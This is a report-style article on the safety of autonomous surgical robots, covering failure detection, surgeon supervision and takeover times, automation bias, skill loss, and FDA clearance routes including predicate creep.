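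Overall accuracy can also hide errors on important structures, because structures that occupy few pixels have little effect on the total. In a test reported in *RobustSurg* (2025), a standard network labelled 97.8% of the pixels in surgical images correctly. But for the hepatic vein, a large vein that drains the liver, the overlap between the area it marked and the true area was only 56% of the two areas combined. For blood, the overlap was 75%.

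The closest example in patients involves TruDi, which is not a robot but a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the sinuses. Its maker added machine learning in 2021. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a lawsuit over an operation in Texas in June 2022. According to the suit, the system misled the surgeon about where his instruments were, and the patient suffered an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Her lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". A clot formed, and she had a stroke after leaving the hospital. Surgeons removed part of her skull to make room for her swollen brain.

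The companies involved deny the allegations, and Reuters couldn't verify them. Tuoi Tre News also reports that the FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the change and at least 100 afterwards. Incident reports like these can't establish a cause. Still, the alleged events show how a plausible but wrong position on a screen could lead to a stroke. If a robot moved the instrument, the same error would directly affect its movements, without a surgeon who might doubt the display.

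### When the robot has no suitable action

A robot can interpret the situation correctly and still be unable to deal with it. Fan and colleagues list four ways surgeons control bleeding: suction, sealing with heat or current, packing the wound, and tying off vessels. Their robot can do the first two, which is more than most robots can do. The kidney robot described earlier had no way to deal with bleeding.

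The robot was tested on seven cuts in a pig's spleen with artificial blood pumped through it. It treated an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface, with at least 97% coverage on four cuts and less than 70% on the other three. These figures don't measure whether the bleeding stopped.

The worst result, 49%, came from a cut 20 mm deep. The robot had no 3D model of the wound, so it planned the hook's path as if the surface were flat, and the hook got stuck in the cut. The robot had no other method to try. This test used an organ outside the body. In a patient, a surgeon would have had to free the hook before packing the wound or tying off the vessel, and the patient would have kept bleeding in the meantime.

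A new source of bleeding would be even harder for this robot to handle. Once the supervisor approves the outline of the wound, the software keeps that outline and its planned path for the rest of the procedure. If another vessel opened a centimetre away, the hook would continue along its original path until someone intervened. The tool-tracking software was also too slow for the team to test the robot properly during continuous bleeding.

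### How a robot might notice

The simplest check is a fixed threshold, such as STAR's 3 mm limit on marker movement. The spleen robot also uses one, stopping if a tool descends 40 mm without detecting contact. Such rules are easy to test, but each detects only the problem it was designed for.

A force limit can detect some contacts that a camera misses. It might have helped over the pools of blood, because liquid barely resists a tool. But a soft organ doesn't resist much either, so the limit would have to be low, and the robot would stop more often for harmless contacts. In keyhole surgery, the entry port also pushes on the tool, which makes the force reading less reliable, as the STAR team found.

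Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and raise an alarm when they output different movements. Because the networks learn from the same examples, their outputs tend to match on familiar images and may differ on unfamiliar ones. But the shared examples can also lead them to make the same mistake, and then the alarm doesn't sound.

A learned detector can instead check whether the images themselves are unusual. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes a general robotics method that is trained only on successful runs and flags unfamiliar sequences as possible failures. Developers therefore don't have to collect examples of every failure, which would be impossible for failures nobody has foreseen.

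Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared several of these approaches in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change after a series of commands, and raises an alarm when the actual change doesn't match. For example, if the robot closes its gripper and lifts but the needle stays on the tissue, each image may look normal even though the sequence doesn't.

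The team used two simulated tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two tasks with a real robot, pulling back artificial tissue and inserting a small tube. The tests included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. The last three columns of the table cover only the simulated tasks.

| Detector | Failures caught (of 320) | False alarms (of 80) | Fake blood on the image (of 40) | Needle or ring slips (of 40) | Needle or ring drops (of 40) |
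|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector, camera on the instrument | 306 (95.6%) | 2 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| New detector, fixed camera | 148 (46.2%) | 0 | 40 | 27 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar images, camera on the instrument | 198 (61.9%) | 2 | 40 | 6 | 26 |
| Disagreement among three networks | 103 (32.2%) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 34 |
| General vision-language model, camera on the instrument | 57 (17.8%) | 13 | 15 | 9 | 4 |

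The detector of unfamiliar images caught every case of fake blood but few slips, where each image looked ordinary on its own. Checking for disagreement among the three networks caught most drops but missed 37 of the 40 cases with fake blood, evidently because the networks still agreed when blood covered much of the image. A robot that relied on disagreement would be poorly protected against bleeding, one of the most common problems in surgery.

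The new detector worked much better, but 95.6% probably overstates how well it would do in an operation. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures deliberately, for example by making the gripper open. The detector missed only 3 of those, compared with 11 of the 90 that happened naturally. It also did much worse with the fixed camera than with the one mounted on the instrument, and ordinary keyhole cameras aren't mounted that way. All the tissue was synthetic, and one person recorded all the demonstrations.

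### False alarms and late alarms

Two false alarms in 80 successful runs is a rate of 2.5%, but each run was a single short task. If each of the 17 tasks in SRT-H's gallbladder sequence had the same chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one during the sequence would be about 35% (1 − 0.975¹⁷).

When failures are rare, false alarms can also outnumber real ones. If the robot failed in 10 of 1,000 tasks, the detector would catch about 9 or 10 of those failures but raise about 25 false alarms in the other 990, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be false.

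Huang and colleagues limited false alarms by setting the threshold at the highest score the detector gave in 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is similar to those, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This argument fails if the next patient is different. An unusual but harmless anatomy could set off the alarm every time. The threshold also provides no guarantee about missed failures, because the team set it without any failed runs.

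The alarms came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began. The spleen robot's hook moves at 1 mm per second during treatment, so it would travel about 1 mm in that time. STAR's needle goes through the bowel in half a second, so an alarm would usually come after the stitch. A detector this slow would mainly help prevent further mistakes.

Detectors may themselves fail on images unlike those they learned from. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to test this, using a monitor trained to recognise when another network has outlined surgical instruments badly. The researchers degraded surgical images with blur, noise, compression and changes in brightness and contrast, then trained the monitor on five of six types of degradation and tested it on the sixth. The outlining network failed on 1.7% of the undegraded test images by a lenient standard and on 6.9% by a stricter one. By the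 lenient standard, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 98.3% of those images, so studies of such monitors need to report missed failures and false alarms separately.

### Why stopping isn't always safe

A bone-milling robot can usually pause while the team locates the bone again, but a surgeon who has to abandon the robot after milling has begun must continue the operation on partly cut bone.

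Stopping can be more dangerous in soft tissue because the patient's condition may worsen while the robot is still. If suction stops, blood covers the wound. If an arm freezes while pulling on an organ, breathing may move the tissue against it, but letting go may cause a half-closed clip to slip off. In kidney surgery, surgeons often clamp the artery to limit bleeding, so a long pause would leave the kidney without blood for longer.

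Withdrawing the instruments can also cause harm. In another of the spleen tests, the hook scarred the tissue on its way out of the wound, partly because an assistant controlled the current with a pedal and the timing was off. Pulling the hook out automatically would have been even riskier in the deepest cut, where it was stuck.

A robot needs a different safe response for each step of the operation. It might keep suction on but turn off the cutting current, or hold a vessel shut while the other arm withdraws. Engineers have to choose these responses in advance and test them as well as the operation itself. A response that works only on clean, still tissue is of little use if the robot stopped because of bleeding.

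The spleen robot has part of such a fallback. It won't accept autonomous commands until the team has saved a recovery position for each arm. If it loses track of a tool while positioning it, the robot pauses for up to three seconds or moves the tool 3 mm to try to find it again, then stops. But the route to a saved position may not be safe, and the robot can't control the bleeding while it waits. Huang and colleagues' detector only raises an alarm, and they leave recovery for future work.

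A surgeon must be ready to take over, with ordinary instruments and enough access to the patient to use them. Khanna and colleagues call for protocols for switching to manual or open surgery if an autonomous robot fails. The surgeon would also need enough time to react and would need to know what the robot has already done, such as which clips are closed and whether any needle is still in the tissue.

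### What a small trial without failures can show

Rare problems may not appear at all in a small trial. As with STAR's stitches, if a robot fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent cases, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The 3/*n* rule used earlier for the TSolution One trial approximates this bound well only for larger trials.

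| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

SRT-H had eight successes and no failures, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at 31%. A team would need 299 successes in a row to get that bound below 1%, or 473 cases in total if one of them failed.

The cases also have to be independent. All seven cuts in the spleen test were in the same spleen, so they provide little information about how the robot would perform on other spleens. *Beyond Uncertainty* tested its monitor on 24,750 degraded images, but they all came from 825 frames in three surgical sequences.

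Even a large trial shows only how a robot performs on patients like those in it. Suppose 2% of patients have an unusual artery, and a robot injures every one of them. A trial with eight randomly chosen patients would have an 85% chance of including none of them (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85). A trial with 299 patients would include about six. If a different robot treated all six successfully, the 95% upper confidence bound on its injury rate in patients with that artery would still be 39%. And if the researchers excluded such patients, as many trials exclude people with deformed joints, the trial would not show how the robot treats them, however many other patients it treated successfully.

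### Surgeons also make mistakes in unfamiliar cases

Human surgeons also misidentify anatomy and have trouble with unexpected bleeding. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that bleeding accounts for 20% to 32% of deaths within 30 days of surgery. A robot that fails in some unusual cases could still be safer than a surgeon who fails in more of them.

This is a good reason not to demand perfection from robots, but it doesn't show that a particular robot is safer. Surgeons can change the plan, ask a colleague for help, pack a wound or decide not to continue, and current robots lack these options.

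A fair comparison would randomly assign unusual cases to a surgeon or a supervised robot. Operations the robot started would count as the robot's, even if a surgeon had to finish them by hand. If the robot's makers excluded difficult patients, the surgeons' results should exclude them too. The surgeons should also be typical of those who would otherwise do the operation, since a robot might be worse than a specialist but better than a surgeon who rarely sees such cases.

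Such a trial would be hard to run on patients. Suppose surgeons cause a serious injury in 10% of cases with a certain unusual anatomy and the robot in 5%. A trial would need about 435 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 2% of patients have that anatomy, hospitals would have to screen about 43,500 people to find the 870 needed.

Researchers can do much of this work on phantoms and animals first, as the STAR team did with its moving bowel, because they can create the same problem as often as they need. In a comparable test for bleeding, they could open a vessel at a random moment and measure how much blood is lost in each group before the bleeding stops.

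One surgeon's misunderstanding affects that surgeon's patients, but a fault in a robot's software could affect patients at every hospital that uses the same version. Correcting the software could protect them all at once, provided someone recognises the pattern of errors.

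## Can a supervising surgeon notice an error and step in in time?

A surgeon can often stop a slow-moving robot before it does serious harm, if something reveals the error. But nobody can react fast enough to stop a needle that goes through the bowel in half a second, and some errors stay hidden until the damage is done. In those cases, someone has to catch the error before the robot moves.

When a robot works by itself, the surgeon approves a plan, watches the robot carry it out and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers call this *supervisory control*. Khanna and colleagues describe this as a change in the surgeon's role from performer to supervisor.

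*On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that more autonomy doesn't reduce human oversight, because staff still position the patient, configure the robot and select its task and path. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, a 2026 interview study, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the operating. But a surgeon in the room can't necessarily prevent an injury.

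### Approving an action or interrupting it

A robot that needs approval for each action waits until the surgeon accepts the next step, but one that the surgeon can only interrupt carries on until someone stops it. When STAR operated on live pigs, its operator could both approve each step and interrupt the robot. A surgeon using TSolution One approves one plan before the operation and can then only interrupt the milling.

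Before approving a stitch, the surgeon has to check where the needle will go and whether the tissue is still where the plan assumes it is, and there is usually time to do this carefully. To interrupt the robot, the surgeon has to know what it is doing, what it should be doing and what it will do next, while the tool is moving. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes this as a large burden, because the supervisor must monitor the robot continuously and predict its actions accurately. The surgeon also needs to know whether it is safe to stop.

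A surgeon giving approval can't catch an error that arises afterwards, such as a bone slipping in its clamp, or one that the display doesn't show. After a bad registration, the cutting path can look perfect on the 3D model even though the real bone is 2 mm away. A surgeon who notices either error can limit the harm by interrupting the robot, but can't undo a cut it has already made.

Approval also becomes less useful if the surgeon gets used to saying yes. The supervisor of Kilmer and colleagues' kidney robot rejected plans often enough to have good reason to examine each one. If only one plan in 500 were wrong, a surgeon could easily start approving them out of habit.

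### From a visible error to a stopped tool

An intervention has five steps:

1. The error becomes visible, audible or detectable in some other way.
2. The surgeon notices it.
3. The surgeon understands what is wrong and what to do about it.
4. The surgeon presses the stop button or takes the controls.
5. The tool stops.

If the tool moves at a constant speed *v* and the first four steps take *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and *t*₄ seconds, the tool travels

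*d* = *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄) + *b*

after the error begins, where *b* is the distance it needs to come to a halt.

Suppose a tool moves at 10 mm per second and the surgeon takes 0.7 seconds to notice an error and press a button. The tool travels 7 mm in that time, more than twice STAR's planned gap between stitches. The 0.7 seconds includes no time for the error to become visible or for the surgeon to understand it. The last column below adds two seconds for understanding.

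| Tool speed (illustrative) | Travel in 0.7 s | Travel in 2.7 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/s | 0.7 mm | 2.7 mm |
| 3 mm/s | 2.1 mm | 8.1 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 7 mm | 27 mm |

A reaction time of 0.7 seconds is realistic for someone who is waiting for a clear signal. In an experiment at Leipzig University Hospital, 14 medical students and recent graduates pressed a foot pedal whenever they heard a sound. They took an average of 0.63 seconds when they had nothing else to do, and about 1.1 seconds while milling an artificial version of the bone behind the ear. A supervisor isn't milling and might be faster, but would usually have to notice a surgical error without a prearranged sound.

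The surgeon can save time by stopping the robot at the first sign of trouble and working out the cause afterwards, as long as a pause is safe at that point in the operation.

A surgeon's fast reactions don't help if an error takes a long time to become visible. The surgeons in the Korean hip operation stopped ROBODOC only after it had cut through the wall of the thigh bone, and a cut into a hidden tumour may not be visible during the operation.

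### Taking over in an emergency

The closest experiment on sudden takeovers used a driving task on a surgical console. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, attached a steering wheel to the hand controls of a da Vinci console and connected it to a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers each went through four scenarios. The car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds while the driver looked away from the console and typed a text message. Then an alarm sounded, and the driver had to take control.

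The alarm came three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road in two scenarios and stayed on the pavement in the other two, where the alarm was false. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to touch the controls when they avoided a collision and 2.8 seconds when they didn't, which left only 0.3 or 0.2 seconds before the car reached the pedestrian.

Levendovics and colleagues found no significant correlation between drivers' takeover time and collisions. Most of the collisions were with the kerb, and they became more common in the second scenario, where the alarm was false but a car was coming the other way. Some drivers may have swerved before they realised the alarm was false.

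The team also asked the drivers about the scene afterwards to measure their *situation awareness*, meaning how well they perceived and understood what was happening. Drivers with better awareness had fewer collisions in the last two scenarios (p = 0.019 and p = 0.033), but these results would not pass a standard correction for testing four scenarios separately. The correlation across all four wasn't significant (p = 0.078). Awareness plausibly matters, but this experiment is only modest evidence that it does.

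The times don't apply directly to surgery. A supervising surgeon shouldn't be texting, and pressing a stop button is easier than steering around a pedestrian. But a surgeon who looked away from the screen would also have to work out what was happening before taking over the instruments, and a quick movement based on a misunderstanding could do harm.

When a handover isn't urgent, people vary widely in how long they need. In an experiment described by EE World, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to take over a simulated car at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. According to Levendovics and colleagues, such handovers typically take 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. If surgeons vary to a similar degree, a robot that hands back control after a fixed countdown should allow enough time for the slowest surgeons, not just the average.

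### Trusting the robot too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation despite evidence against it, or to do nothing because the system gave no warning. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a 2026 article, argues that time pressure and precise-looking numbers make this bias worse in surgery. A probability with two decimal places can seem more certain than the data justify.

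The best measurements come from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
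|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Approving a surgical plan is a similar task, because the surgeon also examines an image alongside a plausible answer from a machine. The effect may be larger or smaller in surgery, though, and the experiment doesn't show how well people notice errors in a moving tool.

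Watching for errors also requires vigilance, the ability to keep paying attention when little happens. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring people's tendency to become complacent, reports that both experts and novices monitor automation too little, and are more likely to do so when it is very reliable. In one of the experiments it reviews, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

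Supervision could therefore become harder as robots improve. STAR's operator had to correct so many stitches in the live pigs that there was little chance to become complacent. If the robot could complete 95% of its joins without help, the supervisor would see a bad stitch in only one operation in 20.

A more reliable robot can be safer overall even if its supervisor pays less attention. Suppose a robot misplaces 10% of its stitches and the supervisor overlooks a tenth of those, so 1% of all stitches stay misplaced. If a better robot misplaces only 1% but its less attentive supervisor overlooks half of those, 0.5% stay misplaced. The better robot makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the number left uncorrected only halves.

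There is less evidence from surgeons themselves. Röttger, Schulze-Kissing, Manzey and colleagues surveyed 213 German surgeons about navigation systems, which show where an instrument is but leave the surgeon to move it. About 20% showed signs of relying on the system too much, but the surgeons also reported less stress and a better sense of where they were in the body. They all used navigation regularly, so they may have been more favourable towards it than other surgeons.

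### Does supervision free the surgeon's attention?

Automation can also help surgeons concentrate. A surgeon who doesn't have to place every stitch has more time to watch for bleeding, check the anatomy and talk to the rest of the team.

The evidence is strongest for robots that take over a secondary task. *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a suction arm that works by itself when software detects that the surgeon has a high mental load. Users finished a suturing exercise 162 seconds faster than when they controlled the suction themselves, and their main instruments were idle for 32% less time. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review, lists other robotic assistants that reduced workload, including one that detects and removes blood. Researchers tested these assistants in simulations, on phantoms or on removed tissue.

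In these examples the surgeon is still operating, with fewer distractions. A surgeon supervising a robot that does the main task may instead have too little to do.

Feeling less busy also doesn't prove that someone has attention to spare. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) tested people who guided a robot along a path by remote control. Participants rated their workload lower when the robot had more autonomy, but they were no better at tapping a steady rhythm at the same time, which should have become easier if this had freed up attention. Their pupils also showed no clear change in mental effort.

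The Leipzig experiment found almost the opposite. Participants milled one bone by hand and another with a drill that stopped automatically near nerves and blood vessels. With that drill, their average heart rate was lower, but they rated their workload higher (13.5 out of 20, compared with 9.3 by hand) and responded to the sound more slowly. Studies of supervising surgeons therefore shouldn't rely on a single measure of workload. Planting errors and counting how many the surgeons catch would be more informative.

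### Making it easier to step in

Slowing the robot down is the simplest remedy. Halving the speed halves the distance the tool travels before the surgeon reacts. To keep that distance under 3 mm with a total delay of 2.7 seconds, the tool could move at no more than about 1.1 mm per second. A whole operation at that speed would take far too long, so it makes more sense to slow down only near important structures. Slowing down doesn't protect against errors the surgeon can't see.

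Forced pauses give the surgeon time to think, but they can be irritating. With the automatic drill in Leipzig, none of the 14 participants injured a nerve or blood vessel, compared with 3 when they worked by hand. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.25 by an exact test). The automatic drill raised the average operating time from 64 to 100 minutes. Many stops were unrelated to danger, for example when the tracking camera lost sight of the drill, and participants had to look up from the microscope to find out why. A drill that slowed down or sounded an alarm might interrupt them less.

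The right amount of supervision depends on the task. In two surgical experiments, *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found that a robot made a simple horizontal incision best with minimal supervision. More complex tasks went better when the user was more involved, though they took longer.

A robot could also show how uncertain it is, so the surgeon knows when to pay closer attention. Wang and colleagues suggest displaying their proposed assistant's detailed reasoning only when its confidence is low or the surgeon asks for it. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* uses uncertainty to decide when a robot should ask a human to take over. These approaches reduce the need for constant watching, but they fail when the robot makes an error with high confidence, and a surgeon who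 has learned to wait for a warning may then be even less likely to notice the error.

In shared control, the surgeon's hands stay on the controls while software assists the movement. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025) compared this with ordinary teleoperation. With shared control, seven novices placed stitches faster, were significantly more accurate while pushing the needle through and reported less effort. An intermediate surgeon and an expert showed similar trends. Shared control should also help the surgeon take over faster, because the surgeon is already moving the instrument.

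But sharing control of a movement can make the software's mistakes harder to correct. *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses* tested three ways for ten people to share control of an artificial limb with software. When the software made large errors, people reacted about as quickly as with manual control if they took turns with the software, but more slowly if both acted at once. Surgical robots differ from artificial limbs, but a surgeon might likewise find it easier to correct a robot if it is always clear which of them is in control.

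Training may help surgeons understand an emergency more than it helps them react quickly. In the driving experiment, awareness improved over the four scenarios and collisions became less common in the last two, but takeover times hardly changed. Ordinary driving experience made no clear difference to awareness or takeover time. By analogy, years of operating by hand may not prepare a surgeon to supervise a robot. However, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports an experiment outside surgery in which expertise affected when and where people intervened, and experts were more consistent. The situation had a larger effect than expertise, though.

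Khanna and colleagues want surgeons to practise recognising a robot's errors and taking over. Simulators suit this training because instructors can make the robot fail at unpredictable moments. Simulations should also include false alarms, so that surgeons practise recognising when nothing is wrong.

### Can a surgeon who rarely operates by hand still rescue the patient?

Surgeons may lose skills they stop using. *The digital scalpel*, a 2026 commentary, points to pilots whose manual flying got worse as they came to rely on autopilot, and argues that surgical training must preserve basic operating skills.

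The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion* discusses a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the large bowel that could become cancer. After the doctors began using AI to help find these growths, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the decline.

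But learning with automation doesn't always harm skills. In a study of only six doctors, those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). In a second Leipzig experiment, 21 medical students practised milling five times, either by hand or with the automatic drill. Both groups then operated by hand without injuring any important structure, and the type of training made no clear difference to how much they improved.

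These studies don't show what happens to a surgeon's skill when they stop sewing. The colonoscopy studies mainly tested whether doctors could spot something. The students in Leipzig moved the drill themselves throughout their training, whereas a surgeon who only watches a robot sew gets no practice with the needle.

Rescuing a failed operation is also harder than doing a routine one. The surgeon may have to take over a half-finished join with a badly placed stitch, or a partly milled bone. If a surgeon is responsible for 100 bowel joins a year and a robot completes 95 of them, the surgeon sews only the five that the robot could not finish. Surgeons who used ROBODOC had more manual practice, partly because the robot failed so often.

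Hospitals could deal with this by having surgeons do some routine operations by hand, or by making sure a colleague who does so is available whenever the robot is in use. Both options would reduce the savings from automation. Hospitals could also test surgeons regularly without the robot. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* similarly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well after the guidance is removed.

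Early trials of autonomous robots may make rescue look easier than it will be later, because the surgeons who supervise them learned to operate by hand. Researchers could test this before these robots become common by asking surgeons with different amounts of recent manual practice to take over half-finished joins on phantoms, then comparing how long each rescue takes and how much pressure the finished join withstands.

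## Who approves these robots, and who is liable when one injures a patient?

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a surgical robot. It has cleared most of these robots because they resemble devices already on the market, often without seeing data from patients. In the European Union, a robot needs a CE mark, and makers of robots that use AI will have further duties from August 2028.

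Who pays when a surgical robot injures a patient depends on what the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer each did. Permission to sell the robot doesn't settle the question, and regulators still largely assume that the surgeon is in control.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a company must do to bring a device to market. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee and colleagues report that the FDA treats surgical robots as class II, or moderate risk.

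| Route | What the company has to show | Share of the 49 robots in the review |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate* | 44 |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, but the FDA can control the device's risks without the strictest rules | 5 |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk (class III) device is itself safe and effective | 0 |

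A 510(k) application relies mainly on laboratory tests. For the knee version of TSolution One, Think Surgical tested the robot's cutting accuracy, software and electrical safety, and tried it on cadavers.

De Novo applications create new categories of device. In February 2024, the FDA granted one for MIRA, a miniature robot for keyhole surgery on the colon. According to Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* (2024), the permission covers only freeing the colon from the surrounding tissue, in adults at least 1.52 m tall who weigh at least 45 kg. Once the FDA grants a De Novo application, other companies can cite the device as a predicate in their own 510(k) applications.

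Premarket approval is the most demanding route and usually requires clinical trials. It also takes much more time and money, and Lee and colleagues warn that this could keep small companies out and leave specialties with small markets further behind.

Only 19 of the 49 robots (39%) had clinical testing data: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2 and 13 of the 42 at level 1. Robots with more autonomy had such data more often, but the seven robots above level 1 are too few to show that the FDA applies a consistent policy.

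A clearance can also rest on very little clinical data. For a 2021 clearance of the keyhole surgery robot Senhance, the company reviewed the records of 34 patients who had acid reflux surgery and compared them with published results, according to Innolitics (2021). None had a complication during surgery, but with only 34 patients, the true complication rate could still be as high as 8.4% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

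A robot cleared for an operation may not improve the outcome patients care about most. According to the FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, the agency cleared robots for procedures such as removing the womb or prostate based on 30 days of follow-up. It hasn't authorised any of them specifically for treating cancer, because nobody has established their effect on survival or recurrence. Surgeons may still use them on cancer patients, since the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine.

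### How small steps can add up

A weakness of the 510(k) route is that small differences can add up, because each new device has to resemble its predicate but not the predicate's predicate. If each robot could cut 0.1 mm less accurately than the one before it and still count as equivalent, the cuts could be 1 mm less accurate after ten generations. The FDA has no fixed allowance of this kind, but differences can also add up in features that are harder to measure, including autonomy.

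In 1993, the FDA cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, which positioned a camera. The agency put it in class II, and Lee and colleagues say this set the precedent for later robots, which now include machines that remove tissue by themselves. Researchers call this extension of precedent *predicate creep*.

The records for TSolution One show one such chain:

| FDA clearance | Device | Predicate |
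|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Hip version | An earlier device |
| October 2019 | Knee version | The 2017 hip version |
| June 2020 | Revised knee version | Two knee versions from 2019 |
| November 2020 | Revised knee version | The June 2020 version |
| April 2021 | Revised knee version | The November 2020 version |

The move from hip to knee was the largest step. In the summary that Innolitics reproduces, Think Surgical argued that operating on the knee raised no new types of safety question. It also cited Mako as a reference device with "similar operational principles", even though a surgeon moves Mako's cutter and TSolution One moves its own.

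That argument alone would have been weak, because a cutter can hit different ligaments, nerves and blood vessels in a knee. But the company also ran the 115-patient trial described earlier. No patient had any of the seven serious complications it counted, compared with an expected rate of 7.6% taken from published studies. If the true rate had been 7.6%, the chance of no cases would have been 0.924¹¹⁵, or about 1 in 9,000. The trial gave good evidence that these complications weren't unusually common, at least in the sort of patients it enrolled.

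The trial's published figure for legs more than 3 degrees from the plan was 11.2%, but this leaves out eight patients. Among all 115 patients, it was 13.0% (15 legs). Three patients also had stiff joints that doctors had to loosen under anaesthetic.

The later steps were smaller. One added three more implant systems to the planning software, according to Innolitics. *K210668 TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2021) shows that the FDA cleared the April 2021 version in 27 days. The same page lists 22 applications by Think Surgical between 2015 and 2026, all successful.

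This chain doesn't look alarming, because the biggest change came with a trial, but a future chain might be different. Lee and colleagues ask whether a robot without machine learning should serve as the predicate for one that has it. They suggest using levels of autonomy to help define what counts as equivalent, so that a company couldn't present a robot that chooses its own movements as a minor variation on one that doesn't. Like Khanna and colleagues, they also raise the possibility of putting the most autonomous robots in class III.

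It would make sense to require patient data whenever a company increases a robot's autonomy in a task where a mistake could cause lasting harm. A rule based only on autonomy would be cruder, because a robot's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do.

### "Not actually a robot"

The FDA says a robotically-assisted surgical device "is not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control".

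FDA's discussion paper *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015) defines these devices as ones with which a surgeon moves instruments through small incisions. That definition doesn't fit an active robot such as TSolution One, which mills an exposed knee, partly because the agency had keyhole surgery in mind.

Other FDA categories include machines that carry out movements while a person supervises. For example, the agency's definition of one type of orthopaedic device, given in Innolitics' *Orthopedic Computer Controlled Surgical System*, covers the "execution of surgical movements with robotically controlled end effectors under user supervision".

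The FDA regulates these robots under legal categories that are older than the robots themselves. It regulates the knee version of TSolution One as a "stereotaxic instrument", which FDA rules define as a rigid frame for guiding probes into the brain or another part of the nervous system. Robots like da Vinci are in the category for endoscopes and their accessories, according to Innolitics' *NAY · System, Surgical, Computer Controlled Instrument*.

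Odd names don't by themselves make a robot unsafe, since reviewers can still ask for suitable tests. But official guidance that assumes a surgeon controls every movement gives hospitals little help with a machine that the surgeon only watches. The FDA checks that manufacturers provide adequate training programmes, but it leaves the supervision and accreditation of surgeons' training to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals.

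### Updating software that learns

Companies normally need a new 510(k) clearance for a significant change to a device. That requirement works for a robot whose software changes once a year, but it would be slow for a learned controller that engineers want to retrain whenever they collect new recordings.

The FDA's answer is the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. When the FDA's guidance was still a draft, Coste, Barbot and Chevalier welcomed the idea in *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems* because they considered the existing rules unsuited to devices that change often.

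A plan for a robot that clips gallbladder ducts might allow the company to retrain it on new recordings of the same operation, if each version passed a fixed set of tests. Those tests would have to cover every task the robot performs, not just the one engineers wanted to improve. A plan to improve clipping shouldn't allow the company to add a new operation.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell which robots such rules affect. Coste and colleagues examined ten robots that they judged to use AI and found that 70% of the manufacturers didn't explicitly say so. But public documents are less detailed than the full applications, so regulators may know more.

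### Technical standards

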